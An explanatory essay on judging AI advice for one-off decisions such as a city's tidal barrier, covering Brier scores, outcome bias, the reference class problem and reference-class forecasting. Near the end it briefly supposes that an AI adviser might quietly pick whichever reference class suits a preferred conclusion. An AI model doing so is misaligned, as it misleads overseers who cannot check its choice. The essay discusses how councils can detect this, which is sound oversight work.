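# Judging AI recommendations on one-of-a-kind decisions

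## Why a single decision is hard to grade

When an AI system recommends a course of action, somebody has to decide how far to rely on it. For most advice, people usually count how often the system was right before. That method fails for one-off decisions, which people make once or very rarely and which have no set of near-identical past cases. Examples include a country's choice of where to bury its nuclear waste and a company's decision whether to merge with its main rival. The result may arrive decades later or never, and nobody can see what the other choice would have led to. Research on how to judge such advice comes from fields including statistics, the psychology of judgement, property valuation and, in recent years, the study of how people can oversee AI systems with more knowledge than they have.

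Every such situation has an adviser, the person or AI system that makes the recommendation, and an overseer, the person or body that must decide how much weight to give it. The overseer usually knows less about the subject than the adviser.

In a hypothetical case, a coastal city asks an AI system whether to build a tidal barrier, a row of gates across the harbour mouth that close against high water. The AI advises the city to build now instead of waiting ten years. It forecasts that the barrier will cost 4 billion euros and open in nine years, and it gives a 70% chance that by 2060 the gates will close more than ten times a year. The city council, as overseer, has no second harbour where it can test the advice, and many of its members will have left office before the gates first close. What evidence could show the council whether the advice was good, and when would that evidence be available?

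### How advisers normally earn a grade

Ordinary grading needs many questions with known answers. To measure how well an AI model reads chest X-rays, a hospital can run it on several thousand scans from patients whose diagnoses later tests confirmed, then count the errors. The confirmed diagnosis is the ground truth, the fact that shows whether a judgement was correct. Developers test language models in much the same way, using benchmarks, which are large sets of questions with known answers.

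Counting right and wrong answers doesn't work when an adviser gives probabilities. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70% has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. But a few hundred days of forecasts can show whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Rain would then fall on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on.

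Checking calibration can reveal errors that an overseer can then correct. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) sorted 85 rain forecasts into bands by stated probability. Rain fell in no more than half of the cases in any band, including the band for 80% and above. An overseer who saw these results could lower the forecasters' high probabilities.

Calibration alone is a weak test, however. Brier also gave an example of ten forecasts, with rain following three of them. A forecaster who had announced a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the rainy occasions from the dry ones. Brier wanted a score that would separate such a forecaster from a skilled one, and that forecasters could not improve by announcing something other than what they believed.

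The result was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 for perfect forecasting to 2 for the worst possible. Most people now count only the event itself, which halves every figure. On the original scale, the ten forecasts scored 0.19, and the constant 30% forecast would have scored 0.42.

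A little algebra shows why forecasters cannot play this system. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and announces q. On the modern scale the forecaster should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The announced figure, q, appears only in the last term, which is zero only when q equals p, so honesty gives the best expected score. This result depends on squaring the gap. If the penalty were the plain gap, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

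*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other announcement does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed proper scoring rules into a general method for assessing forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. Developers of AI forecasting systems now use them too, scoring forecasts on hundreds or thousands of questions whose outcomes have since become known.

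### What goes missing

The city council can do almost none of this, for more than one reason. The reasons need separate treatment because a check that gets around one may not address the others.

The most obvious difficulty is that there will be at most one outcome. The city builds one barrier, at one cost, so there are no other cases to average over and no frequencies to compare with the stated probabilities. An overseer who faces only this difficulty can look for outcomes elsewhere. Comparable projects may supply some, and so may seed questions, which are questions from the adviser's field whose answers the adviser does not know but the overseer knows or soon will.

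Outcomes from elsewhere don't show what would have happened if this council had chosen differently. "Build now" is a comparison between two futures, and the council will see only one of them. If the barrier opens on time and holds back a great flood in 2050, the advice will look excellent, but that won't show that building now was better than waiting. A city that had waited ten years might also have had its gates ready by then, perhaps with a better design and another decade of sea-level measurements to draw on. Doctors face the same problem with every patient, since nobody sees how a treated patient would have fared untreated. Medicine deals with this by giving the treatment to one large group and withholding it from another, which nobody can do with one city. Even if all three of the AI's forecasts came true, the comparison between building and waiting would still rest on a guess about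 the option the council didn't take.

Delay is a separate problem, and it can occur even when there are many outcomes to check. A life insurer that sells thousands of thirty-year policies will eventually learn how good its mortality forecasts were, but too late to change the price of those policies. In the barrier case, the council will learn the cost and the opening date in about nine years. It can't check the closure forecast until 2060, although tide gauges will show well before then whether the water is rising as fast as the AI assumed. Even if the council finds in 2060 that a model from the 2020s gave good probabilities, it will have learned little about whatever AI system it uses by then.

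People may also disagree about what counts as success, even when they know all the facts. Householders want dry streets, the port wants few closures because each one stops the ships, and naturalists worry about the mudflats behind the gates. If in 2060 the gates close 25 times a year, the homes are dry and the port has lost a third of its trade, no measurement will settle whether the advice was right. Some researchers would call this a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success, on which competent people may disagree. The recommendation's forecasts can be checked against a ground truth, at least in principle, but there is none for how to weigh homes against trade. If an overseer leaves that weighing to the adviser, no track record can show that the adviser does it well.

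Real decisions have these troubles to different degrees. An election forecast concerns one event, but the result comes within months and usually nobody disputes it. Grading school essays yields thousands of cases a week, but people keep disagreeing about what makes an essay good. The tidal barrier is a hard case because it has all four troubles, though such cases are not rare in public life.

### How little one outcome reveals

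Even a prompt, undisputed outcome is weak evidence about who had the better probabilities. Suppose adviser A gives an event an 80% chance, adviser B gives it 60%, and the event happens. The standard measure of the strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability A gave to what happened divided by the probability B gave to it. Here it is 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. An overseer who began with no preference, and who assumes that one of the two has the right figure, should now put the chance that it is A at 57%, only slightly above the initial 50%.

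If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.4, or 2 to 1 in B's favour. That surprising result would be stronger evidence than the expected one, but if A is right, it happens only one time in five.

Over a run of independent cases the ratios multiply, or, what comes to the same thing, their logarithms add up. If A's figures are right, and the two advisers keep giving 80% and 60%, the average gain per case is

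0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.0915.

To reach odds of 20 to 1 in A's favour, which is strong but not conclusive evidence, the total has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing that by the average gain per case gives roughly 33 cases. At nine years per barrier, 33 barriers would take almost three centuries to build. Forecasts closer together than 80% and 60% need even more cases. If A says 75% and B says 70%, and A is right, the same calculation gives nearly 500.

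Brier scores lead to the same conclusion. Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, examined how well forecasting tournaments identify the best forecasters. He starts from the formula above, summed over all the questions, and splits the expected score into two parts. One depends only on the true probabilities, so it is the same for every contestant, and the other comes from the contestant's own errors. With a true probability of 80%, the shared part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and B's own error adds (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Chance therefore accounts for four-fifths of B's expected penalty, and A should expect the same 0.16 from chance. In any single case, chance outweighs the difference in skill, since A beats B by 0.12 when the event happens and loses by 0.28 when it does not. After ten cases, there is still a 12% chance that B, the worse forecaster, is ahead, and a 20% chance of a tie.

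The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart is open to dispute. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from a simulation that even with 100 questions, a real difference in skill could be statistically insignificant more than half of the time. One reader objected that this mainly shows how small the simulated difference was. The reader pointed out that even among the top twenty forecasters in a recent tournament, average scores differed by about 0.05, which the reader equated with the highest noise level in the simulation. If real gaps are usually at least that large, 100 questions may often be enough, but a one-off decision provides only one.

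Choosing a forecaster by who did best on one question can be misleading. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, whose author competes in forecasting contests, reports that the best performer on a single question is invariably someone overconfident who bet 0% or 100% on the day the question opened and got lucky. The author's own rank across small sets of questions ranged from the top 0.1% to around the 60th percentile. The best result came on about a dozen questions where the author had often said 20% when the crowd said 40%, and none of the events happened. The author put this down partly to luck. A strictly proper scoring rule does not prevent the problem, because it rewards honest forecasts with the best average score, while first place on one question still goes to whoever was most extreme in the right direction. A council that consulted ten AI systems about its last big project,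 and now trusts whichever came closest, may well have selected for overconfidence.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People still draw firm conclusions from single outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty students short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision itself, and the thinking behind it, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases.

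Each student read both versions, some way apart, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. In a preregistered replication by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 692 people each read only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure.

Believing that outcomes shouldn't count seems to do little to stop people from counting them. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no, yet those seven showed the bias as a group. In the replication, most people thought the outcome should count. The 44 who disagreed still gave an average rating of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

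The bias extends to what the rejected option would have produced. Baron and Hershey described a man who chose a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid $300. The city council will never see how its own alternative would have turned out, but it may see a neighbouring city that decided to wait and went the next twenty years without a flood. The same bias would then make the advice to build look worse.

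Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which outcomes can legitimately inform the evaluation of a decision. The first is a series of similar decisions, where each result helps to establish the odds for the next, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually shows how many are red. This does not apply to a one-off decision, because no similar decisions follow it. The second is when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew. A bad result is then weak evidence that the decision-maker ignored a warning, and it becomes more useful when decision-makers have a motive to misrepresent their information. Overseers of AI advisers often lack this knowledge, since they may have no reliable way to tell what a model took into account. If the barrier ends up costing 9 billion euros, the council has some reason to suspect that the AI missed something, but a record of what the AI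 considered at the time would be better evidence.

### The reference class problem

When one case doesn't have enough outcomes to judge by, the natural remedy is to look at outcomes from similar cases. An insurer does this when it prices a life insurance policy using the death rate among people of the same age and health. The group of past cases used for the estimate is called the reference class, and philosophers of probability have struggled with how to choose it since the nineteenth century.

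The English logician John Venn asked for the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of Englishmen aged fifty, the class of consumptives, and many others, and their survival rates differ. Hans Reichenbach, who named this the problem of the reference class, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The advice is sensible, but a narrower class that resembles Smith more closely also has fewer members to count, and a class of people like him in every respect would contain only Smith.

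Reichenbach's rule, which is to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics, sometimes gives no answer. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about whether Alfred, who attended a rodeo, paid to get in. Of everyone who attended, 99% did not pay. Alfred is Canadian and a former Boy Scout, and the share who did not pay was 33% among the Canadians and 10% among the former Boy Scouts. The probability that Alfred did not pay is therefore 99%, 33% or 10%, depending on which group is used. The rule discards the 99% because the whole crowd is the widest group. It cannot choose between the other two figures because neither group contains the other. The narrower group of Canadian former Boy Scouts would settle the matter, but Alfred is its only member, so it provides no statistics about other people like him.

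*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) addresses this situation, in which there are good frequencies for two classes but none for their overlap. People can use a formal rule of this kind to combine the 10% and the 33%, but they still cannot check whether the combined figure suits Alfred, because they have no other case identical to his.

The barrier has the same difficulty. Suppose, inventing the figures again, that 80% of large public works in the country went over budget, 50% of tidal barriers abroad did, and 30% of the projects that this city's port authority managed did. An AI system could defend any of these as the relevant comparison. An overseer who receives only one percentage can't see that a choice was made, and a system that is biased toward building can give a low figure without saying anything false. The council can at least ask which other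 comparisons the AI considered and what each would have implied. People also make the opposite mistake of treating their project as so unusual that no past case bears on it, which planning researchers call uniqueness bias.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the view that a probability is a frequency. The classical account counts equally possible cases, so somebody has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence used. Those who think of probability as a physical tendency must say which features of the situation the tendency belongs to. Accounts based on degrees of belief have the same problem once they require beliefs to be constrained by something, such as known frequencies. A more permissive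 version, which accepts any coherent set of beliefs, avoids the problem but leaves it unclear why anyone should let such numbers guide their actions.

Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probability as basic. There is then a probability that Alfred failed to pay given that he attended, another given that he is Canadian, and so on. These do not conflict, because none of them is *the* probability that he failed to pay. This removes the question of which figure is the true one but, as Hájek concedes, does not tell anyone which figure to act on. The AI's 70% is likewise always 70% given some description of the case, so the council is entitled to ask what the description left out.

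### Disagreement over many cases and over one

Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem has no statistical solution for a single individual. They argue that it largely goes away for anyone who makes predictions about many individuals, and the reason shows what a one-off decision lacks.

They start from a test that any predictive model should pass. A model f assigns each person e a probability f(e), and F(e) is the outcome, 1 or 0. The model is ε-consistent with a reference class S if

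| E[f(e) | e ∈ S] − E[F(e) | e ∈ S] | ≤ ε,

where E stands for the average over the members of S. In words, the average prediction for the group has to match the rate at which the event actually occurred in the group, to within a small margin ε. If a model gives the members of some group an average risk of 32%, and 30% of them turn out to have the event, the model passes with a margin of five points. A model can pass for many overlapping groups at once, and computer scientists have methods for building models that do.

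Passing a check on group averages does not determine the prediction for any one person, because a single prediction hardly changes the average of a large group. Two models could therefore both pass for every group that anyone thought to check and still disagree about Alfred, or even about thousands of people. This looks like the reference class problem again, on a larger scale.

Roth and Tolbert treat the cases where two models disagree as a new reference class. Suppose two models predict which of 10,000 patients will return to hospital within twelve weeks. For 2,000 of these patients, the first model gives clearly lower figures than the second, averaging 30% against 50%. Because the averages are 20 points apart, at least one must differ from the group's true rate by at least ten points. Suppose the hospital checks its records and finds that 46% of the 2,000 returned. The first model's average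 was 16 points too low, so adding 16 points to each of its predictions for this group reduces its average squared error on the group by 0.16², or about 0.026.

The hospital can then compare the two models again, find the next group on which they differ, and repeat. Each round lowers at least one model's Brier score by some minimum amount, and since the score cannot fall below zero, the process has to stop. When it does, the models give nearly the same predictions in nearly all cases. Roth and Tolbert estimate that for models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, bringing them to within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. Large health systems have enough patients to supply that much data.

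With only one patient in the group, the first model might predict a 30% chance that the patient comes back, and the second 50%. If the patient does come back, the observed rate is 100%, which is far from both predictions and would be even if one of them were exactly right. We cannot estimate a rate from one outcome, so this outcome cannot show that either model was wrong.

An overseer with two AI advisers can still get some use out of the procedure. If both systems make many forecasts about ordinary matters, such as construction delays or repair costs, the overseer can find where they disagree and correct whichever one the data contradict. This should make both better general forecasters, but it only partly helps with the barrier. Even after the procedure, the two systems can differ widely on a small share of cases, and an unusual case seems more likely than most to be one of them. The guarantee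 also covers only cases from the same population as the data, and there are nowhere near 34,000 tidal barriers.

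## Forecasting from comparable past cases

A city considering a tidal barrier may find only ten or fifty large coastal projects to compare it with. Reference-class forecasting can produce a usable estimate from a group of that size. The forecaster sets aside the details of the plan and looks at how similar projects turned out, which psychologists call taking the outside view. Someone taking the inside view works from the plan, adding up the tasks, the prices and the difficulties that seem likely. An overseer who knows little about gates or tides can still use reference-class forecasting, because it mainly requires a list of finished projects with their estimated and actual costs.

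The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw how much the two views can differ while helping to write a curriculum for Israeli high schools. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story. Each team member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this when making the first estimate but hadn't used it. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

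*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977; published 1979), a report for the US Defense Department, explains why planners are often too optimistic. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each setback may be unlikely, but with twenty independent ones at 5% each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. Planners who picture the work going step by step tend to underestimate this combined risk. The wording of the question also matters. Asking what a new product will cost to develop leads people to break the cost into parts, while asking by what percentage it will exceed its budget reminds them of other products that did. Kahneman and Tversky offered their remedy only as a suggestion because nobody had tested it systematically. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) later blamed over-optimistic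 forecasts on the inside view and described decision-makers' strong tendency to treat each problem as unique.

### Working out the barrier's cost

Suppose the council wants to check the AI's estimate of 4 billion euros. It starts by choosing a reference class, which has to be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough that its members resemble the barrier. It picks the ten large coastal works the country has finished since 1980.

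It then builds the distribution of outcomes by comparing each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. The ten overruns, invented for this example, are −5%, 0%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 90% and 160%.

Next, the council places the barrier in this distribution. Under Flyvbjerg's rule, planners may assume a smaller overrun than the class suggests only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did. Without such evidence about the AI, the council assumes that the barrier's overrun will follow the same distribution as those of the past projects.

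Finally, the council decides what risk of an overrun it will accept and reads off the uplift, the percentage to add to the estimate. Half of the projects overran by less than 25%, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values, so a budget with a 50% risk is 5 billion euros. Eight of the ten stayed within 60%, so limiting the risk to 20% requires 6.4 billion. To reduce it to 10%, the council would need 7.6 billion.

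Ten cases are too few to make these risks as exact as they look. If the barrier is one more draw from the group, its overrun is equally likely to fall below the lowest of the ten past values, above the highest, or in any of the nine gaps between them. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest value is therefore 8 in 11, or 73%, and the chance that it is more than 160% is 1 in 11. In a class of 172 projects, this discrepancy almost disappears.

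The right uplift also depends on what the council is deciding. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) notes that people typically accept different levels of risk when they ask whether a project is economically viable and when they ask whether they can afford it. A city with one barrier and no reserves has good reason to budget 6.4 billion euros. But to decide whether the barrier is worth building, the council should compare the benefits with the average cost, which is 5.7 billion after adding the average overrun of 42.5%. If the benefits are worth 6 billion, the barrier passes this test, but a council that compared them with the 6.4 billion budget would reject it.

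### From Edinburgh to general use

The British government adopted the method after its Treasury concluded in 2003 that planners of public projects were systematically too optimistic. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to calculate uplifts, the percentages to add to cost estimates, from completed projects. From August 2004, local authorities that wanted money for transport schemes had to apply them. For roads, the uplift was 15% if planners accepted a 50% risk of overrun and 32% if they accepted only a 20% risk. The corresponding figures were 23% and 55% for bridges and tunnels, and 40% and 57% for rail. The road figures came from 172 projects and the rail figures from only 46, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

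The first recorded use came two months later, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and had added 25% for contingencies and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, replaced that 25% with the rail uplifts. This gave £357 million at a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million at a 20% risk. Arup thought even these figures were probably low, because the government had designed the uplifts for plans at a later stage.

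The inquiry report on the Edinburgh trams concludes that quantitative risk analysis, which was supposed to reduce optimism bias, seems to have increased it. An AI system can produce a long list of risks with cost estimates in minutes, so the length of the list doesn't show that its total is realistic.

Forecasters have since applied the method to much larger projects, including London's Crossrail railway, whose cost *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) puts at £16 billion. Britain and then Denmark made the method compulsory for government transport projects, and several other governments have used it on individual projects.

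### Projects that only seem unique

Planners who believe their project has no precedent are unlikely to look for a reference class. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. About 27% answered seven or higher. Each additional point was associated with a cost overrun five percentage points higher on average, or 45 points between the two ends of the scale.

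The researchers then took the 59 projects rated seven or higher and looked for precedents among 6,219 others. They found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry for every one. One manager at a logistics company had given the top rating to installing a standard warehouse program because nobody had installed it in the Czech Republic before. The company already used the program at nearly 1,000 other sites.

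*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024), the working paper behind the article, gives several reasons for caution. The cost result is based on 167 projects with usable cost data, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of one point runs from 1.1 to 8.7 percentage points. The researchers found no significant link with delays or benefit shortfalls, for which they had fewer data. Only 34 of the 365 organisations they approached supplied records.

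Managers also gave their ratings after the projects had ended. A manager whose costs had doubled may have decided in hindsight that the project was unusual. The working paper concedes that its statistics cannot rule this out, but argues that the belief probably led to the overruns rather than the reverse. The article states outright that the bias caused the overruns, which correlational data can't establish. All of the projects were in IT. The lead author helped to devise the British uplifts and has promoted the method ever since.

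The search for precedents relied on the researchers' own judgment of what counted as similar. One earlier project is enough to learn from, but not enough to build a distribution. Every project they checked had a precedent, so the data can't be used to tell how a project without one would perform. The study also doesn't test the remedy of comparing a business case with a record of past projects. The survey included a question about whether planners had done this, but the final statistical models don't include the answer.

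The finding still gives an overseer a reason to doubt any adviser, human or AI, who says nothing comparable exists. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts are essentially unique, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues report that hundreds of project managers on their courses have failed to name a convincing example of a unique project. But those managers were looking for any precedent, which is much easier to find than a group of cases large enough for statistics.

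### A floor from another field

A precedent can be useful even when it is a different kind of project. In 2004, a senior Swedish official needed to know how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling its power plants and storing the waste. Hardly any country had dismantled a reactor as planned, so there was no obvious reference class. Consultants had estimated the cost and the risk that it would rise.

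The official compared the consultants' report with figures Flyvbjerg had published on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways. They had given nuclear decommissioning a lower cost risk than these ordinary projects. This made little sense, since people have built roads for centuries and usually finish them within ten years, whereas the nuclear work would take decades and nobody had much experience of it.

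Flyvbjerg at first declined to help because he had no data on decommissioning. The official then suggested using the transport figures as a floor. Sweden would assume that the nuclear risk was at least as high, start collecting money on that basis, and adjust the payments as it learned more. The government adopted the approach. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tell the story as an example of Flyvbjerg's own uniqueness bias.

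This argument assumes only that a slow, unfamiliar project is at least as risky as a quicker, familiar one, so the two kinds of project don't have to be alike. But a floor doesn't indicate how far above it the true figure lies, and Flyvbjerg and his colleagues do not report how the Swedish floor compared with later costs.

The council can use the same reasoning even if it has no data on other barriers. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that the barrier will cost less than 4.6 billion euros, which is 15% above the 4 billion estimate. For the same 80% chance, the British uplift was 32% for roads (a budget of about 5.3 billion) and 55% for bridges and tunnels (6.2 billion). The AI's forecast therefore implies that a tidal barrier needs a smaller allowance for overruns than a road, and the AI ought to explain why.

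### What critics dispute

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method and finds generally favourable but mixed results. The method improved cost forecasts in tests on 420 public buildings in Turkey. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for it, perhaps because the estimates were already good. It did not improve the estimates on a large Danish public project, and the researcher who followed that project blamed the political process that produced them.

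Critics also question the theory behind the method. Flyvbjerg attributes cost overruns to optimism and to deliberate understatement by people seeking project approval. If estimates were merely inaccurate, he argues, the errors would average near zero and shrink as techniques improved. Instead, rail projects overran by 44.7% on average, and the accuracy of cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Peter Love and other critics put more weight on complexity and honest error, and point to estimators who were too pessimistic. Even without bias, errors need not average zero. A project's cost can triple but can't fall by more than 100%, so an honest estimate of the most likely cost will usually be below the average cost.

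The dispute matters when the adviser is an AI because an overrun is the gap between a project's cost and somebody's estimate. A correction based on past overruns therefore reflects the habits of past estimators as well as the nature of the projects, and an AI may have quite different habits. If its 4 billion euros already includes an allowance for the overruns of similar projects, adding 60% counts them twice. Love and his co-authors call the method a "contingency on a contingency". The council could avoid this by comparing final costs directly, for example per metre of gate, but Kahneman and Tversky recommended percentages because absolute costs vary so much between projects. At the least, the council needs to know what the AI's figure already includes.

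Sponsors who expect an official to add 40% to their first estimate can lower it to compensate. Flyvbjerg also warns that contractors may spend a generous reserve because it is there, so he recommends tight contracts and strict cost control alongside the uplifts.

Even someone with no stake in the result has to balance how similar the past cases are against how many there are. In their review, Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), who interviewed 76 project managers and examined 52 projects. Forecasts became more accurate as the researchers matched projects on more properties, but each added property left fewer projects to compare and made the results less reliable. Another study in the review found that forecasting from past projects beat two standard techniques only when those projects were similar enough to the new one.

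A better cost forecast can lead to worse decisions. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, asked what would have happened if the World Bank had used the method on 57 hydropower projects built between 1975 and 2015. It would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that proved worthwhile, and the lost benefits would have exceeded the avoided losses. Errors in the dams' estimated value were closely related to errors in their estimated benefits and only weakly related to errors in their estimated costs.

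These results come from a single study and cover only dams the bank had chosen to finance, which may have been better than the proposals it turned down. They still suggest that correcting costs while leaving benefits alone can bias a decision against building. The barrier's main benefit is avoided flood damage, so the council also needs to know how accurate forecasts of avoided damage have been elsewhere.

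### When there are too few close cases

An ordinary reference class treats every past project as either in or out. Similarity weighting keeps more of them but gives the closest ones more influence, much as property valuers rely most on the sales that best match a building. The idea comes from case-based decision theory, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed as a complement to the standard theory of expected utility. As *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) explains, they meant it for situations where people don't know which states of the world are possible. In its basic form, the value of an option a in the present problem p is

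U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r),

where the sum runs over remembered cases in which somebody chose a. In each case, q is the past problem, u(r) is the value of its result, and s(p, q) is its similarity to the present one.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, combined this theory with reference classes to create similarity-based forecasting. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) describe the procedure in *Deciding How to Decide*. Several people rate how similar each past case is to the new one, and simple statistics turn their ratings into a forecast. The simplest version is a weighted average. Suppose the coastal projects with overruns of 20%, 90% and 160% had large moving gates, and the raters give them twice the weight of the other seven. The average overrun rises from 42.5% to about 53%, and the barrier's expected cost rises from 5.7 to 6.1 billion euros.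 With weights of ten to one, the average would be 77%, but the forecast would depend almost entirely on three projects.

Lovallo and his co-authors found that similarity-based forecasts of film revenues were better than those from regression models. In a separate test on private-equity investments, forecasts based on a whole class of analogies were better than those based on a few familiar ones. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an experiment in which staff at a private-equity company expected a median return of about 50% on a current investment, then found that this was more than double the return on the most similar investments. But films and investments are plentiful and produce results within a few years, so these tests provide little evidence of how well people can judge which past cases are similar to a tidal barrier.

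Forecasters can also mix the class with the inside view. Kahneman and Tversky's formula is

forecast = class average + ρ × (inside estimate − class average),

where ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and the outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. The editor would correctly pick the better seller in 80% of pairs, and doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives a rough ρ of 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If the AI gives specific reasons to expect no overrun on the barrier, and the council sets ρ at 0.3, the forecast overrun is about 30% and the expected cost 5.2 billion euros.

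Bayesian methods follow the same logic. They start with the distribution of outcomes in the class and update it with evidence about the project. A 2014 study by Bordley, included in a review by Cantarelli and colleagues, found that in simulated decisions, not real projects, such a mixture had smaller errors than either forecast alone. The weight is hard to choose for a one-off decision because there is no record of similar predictions from which to calculate ρ. An AI system may also have learned about the past projects during training and used them in its inside estimate, in which case the mixture counts the same evidence twice.

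When a project has no close precedents, planners can divide it into parts that do. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a bank that did this with seemingly unique IT programmes. For example, it asked other teams how long they had taken to set up a test environment. Planners could divide the barrier into foundations, steel gates, dredging and control software. But listing components is also how people slip into the inside view, which Kahneman and Tversky warned against. If five parts each have an 80% chance of staying within budget, and the risks are independent, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Precedents for the separate parts also don't cover problems in fitting them together. Researchers who study the cost of fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built commercially, recommend adding whole projects of similar novelty and complexity from other fields to the comparison.

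### What to ask of an AI adviser

AI systems can assemble a reference class in minutes, which removes much of the work that used to discourage planners. They can just as quickly go through dozens of classes and report the one that suits a conclusion. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for instance if training has favoured answers that users find convincing. The council should therefore ask for the full list of classes with their forecasts, and for the reason behind the choice. With invented figures again, the list might look like this:

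| Reference class | Projects | Over budget | Cost at 50% risk | Cost at about 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large coastal works in the country | 10 | 8 | €5.0 billion | €6.4 billion |
| Tidal barriers abroad | 6 | 3 | €4.4 billion | €8.4 billion |
| Projects of the city's port authority | 20 | 6 | €4.0 billion | €4.6 billion |

The budget of 4.6 billion euros in the last row is based on the assumption that a barrier resembles the port authority's usual work, which may be mostly quay repairs. The foreign barriers are the closest match, but their figure of 8.4 billion depends on one project out of six. The council may reasonably plan for a wide range of costs rather than rely fully on any one row.

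The AI's reason for choosing a class of past cases should explain why the same causes are likely to be at work in the new case. *The Outside View's Domain*, an online essay, shows what can go wrong without such an explanation. In an imaginary dialogue, Plato argues that life comes from death as waking comes from sleep. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. Courtney and his co-authors give a better example when they discuss how McDonald's might respond to public concern about obesity. They suggest studying the tobacco, gambling and firearms industries, which sell very different products but have also faced a public that regards them as harmful.

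The council should also check the cases against original accounts and ask which ones are missing. A class of completed projects leaves out abandoned ones, and in Kahneman's curriculum story, 40% of the teams abandoned theirs.

Cantarelli and colleagues recommend clear rules for including projects, and separate teams for the original estimate and the correction, to make it harder to choose a reference class for the answer it gives. A council using an AI can require the rules before anyone looks up the overruns. It can also give several AI systems a neutral description of the barrier, without the first AI's recommendation, and ask each to choose a class. Cantarelli and colleagues list as an open question how much the forecast varies when different managers make this choice. The council could measure the variation among AI systems in an afternoon, although systems trained on similar data may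 agree because they share mistakes.

All of this applies to the rejected option too. The AI advised building now instead of waiting ten years, so the council should ask what happened in cities that postponed their barriers, including how costs changed and what floods occurred during the delay. If the AI uses past projects to forecast the results of building but only a plausible story to forecast the results of waiting, the council has an outside view of only one option.

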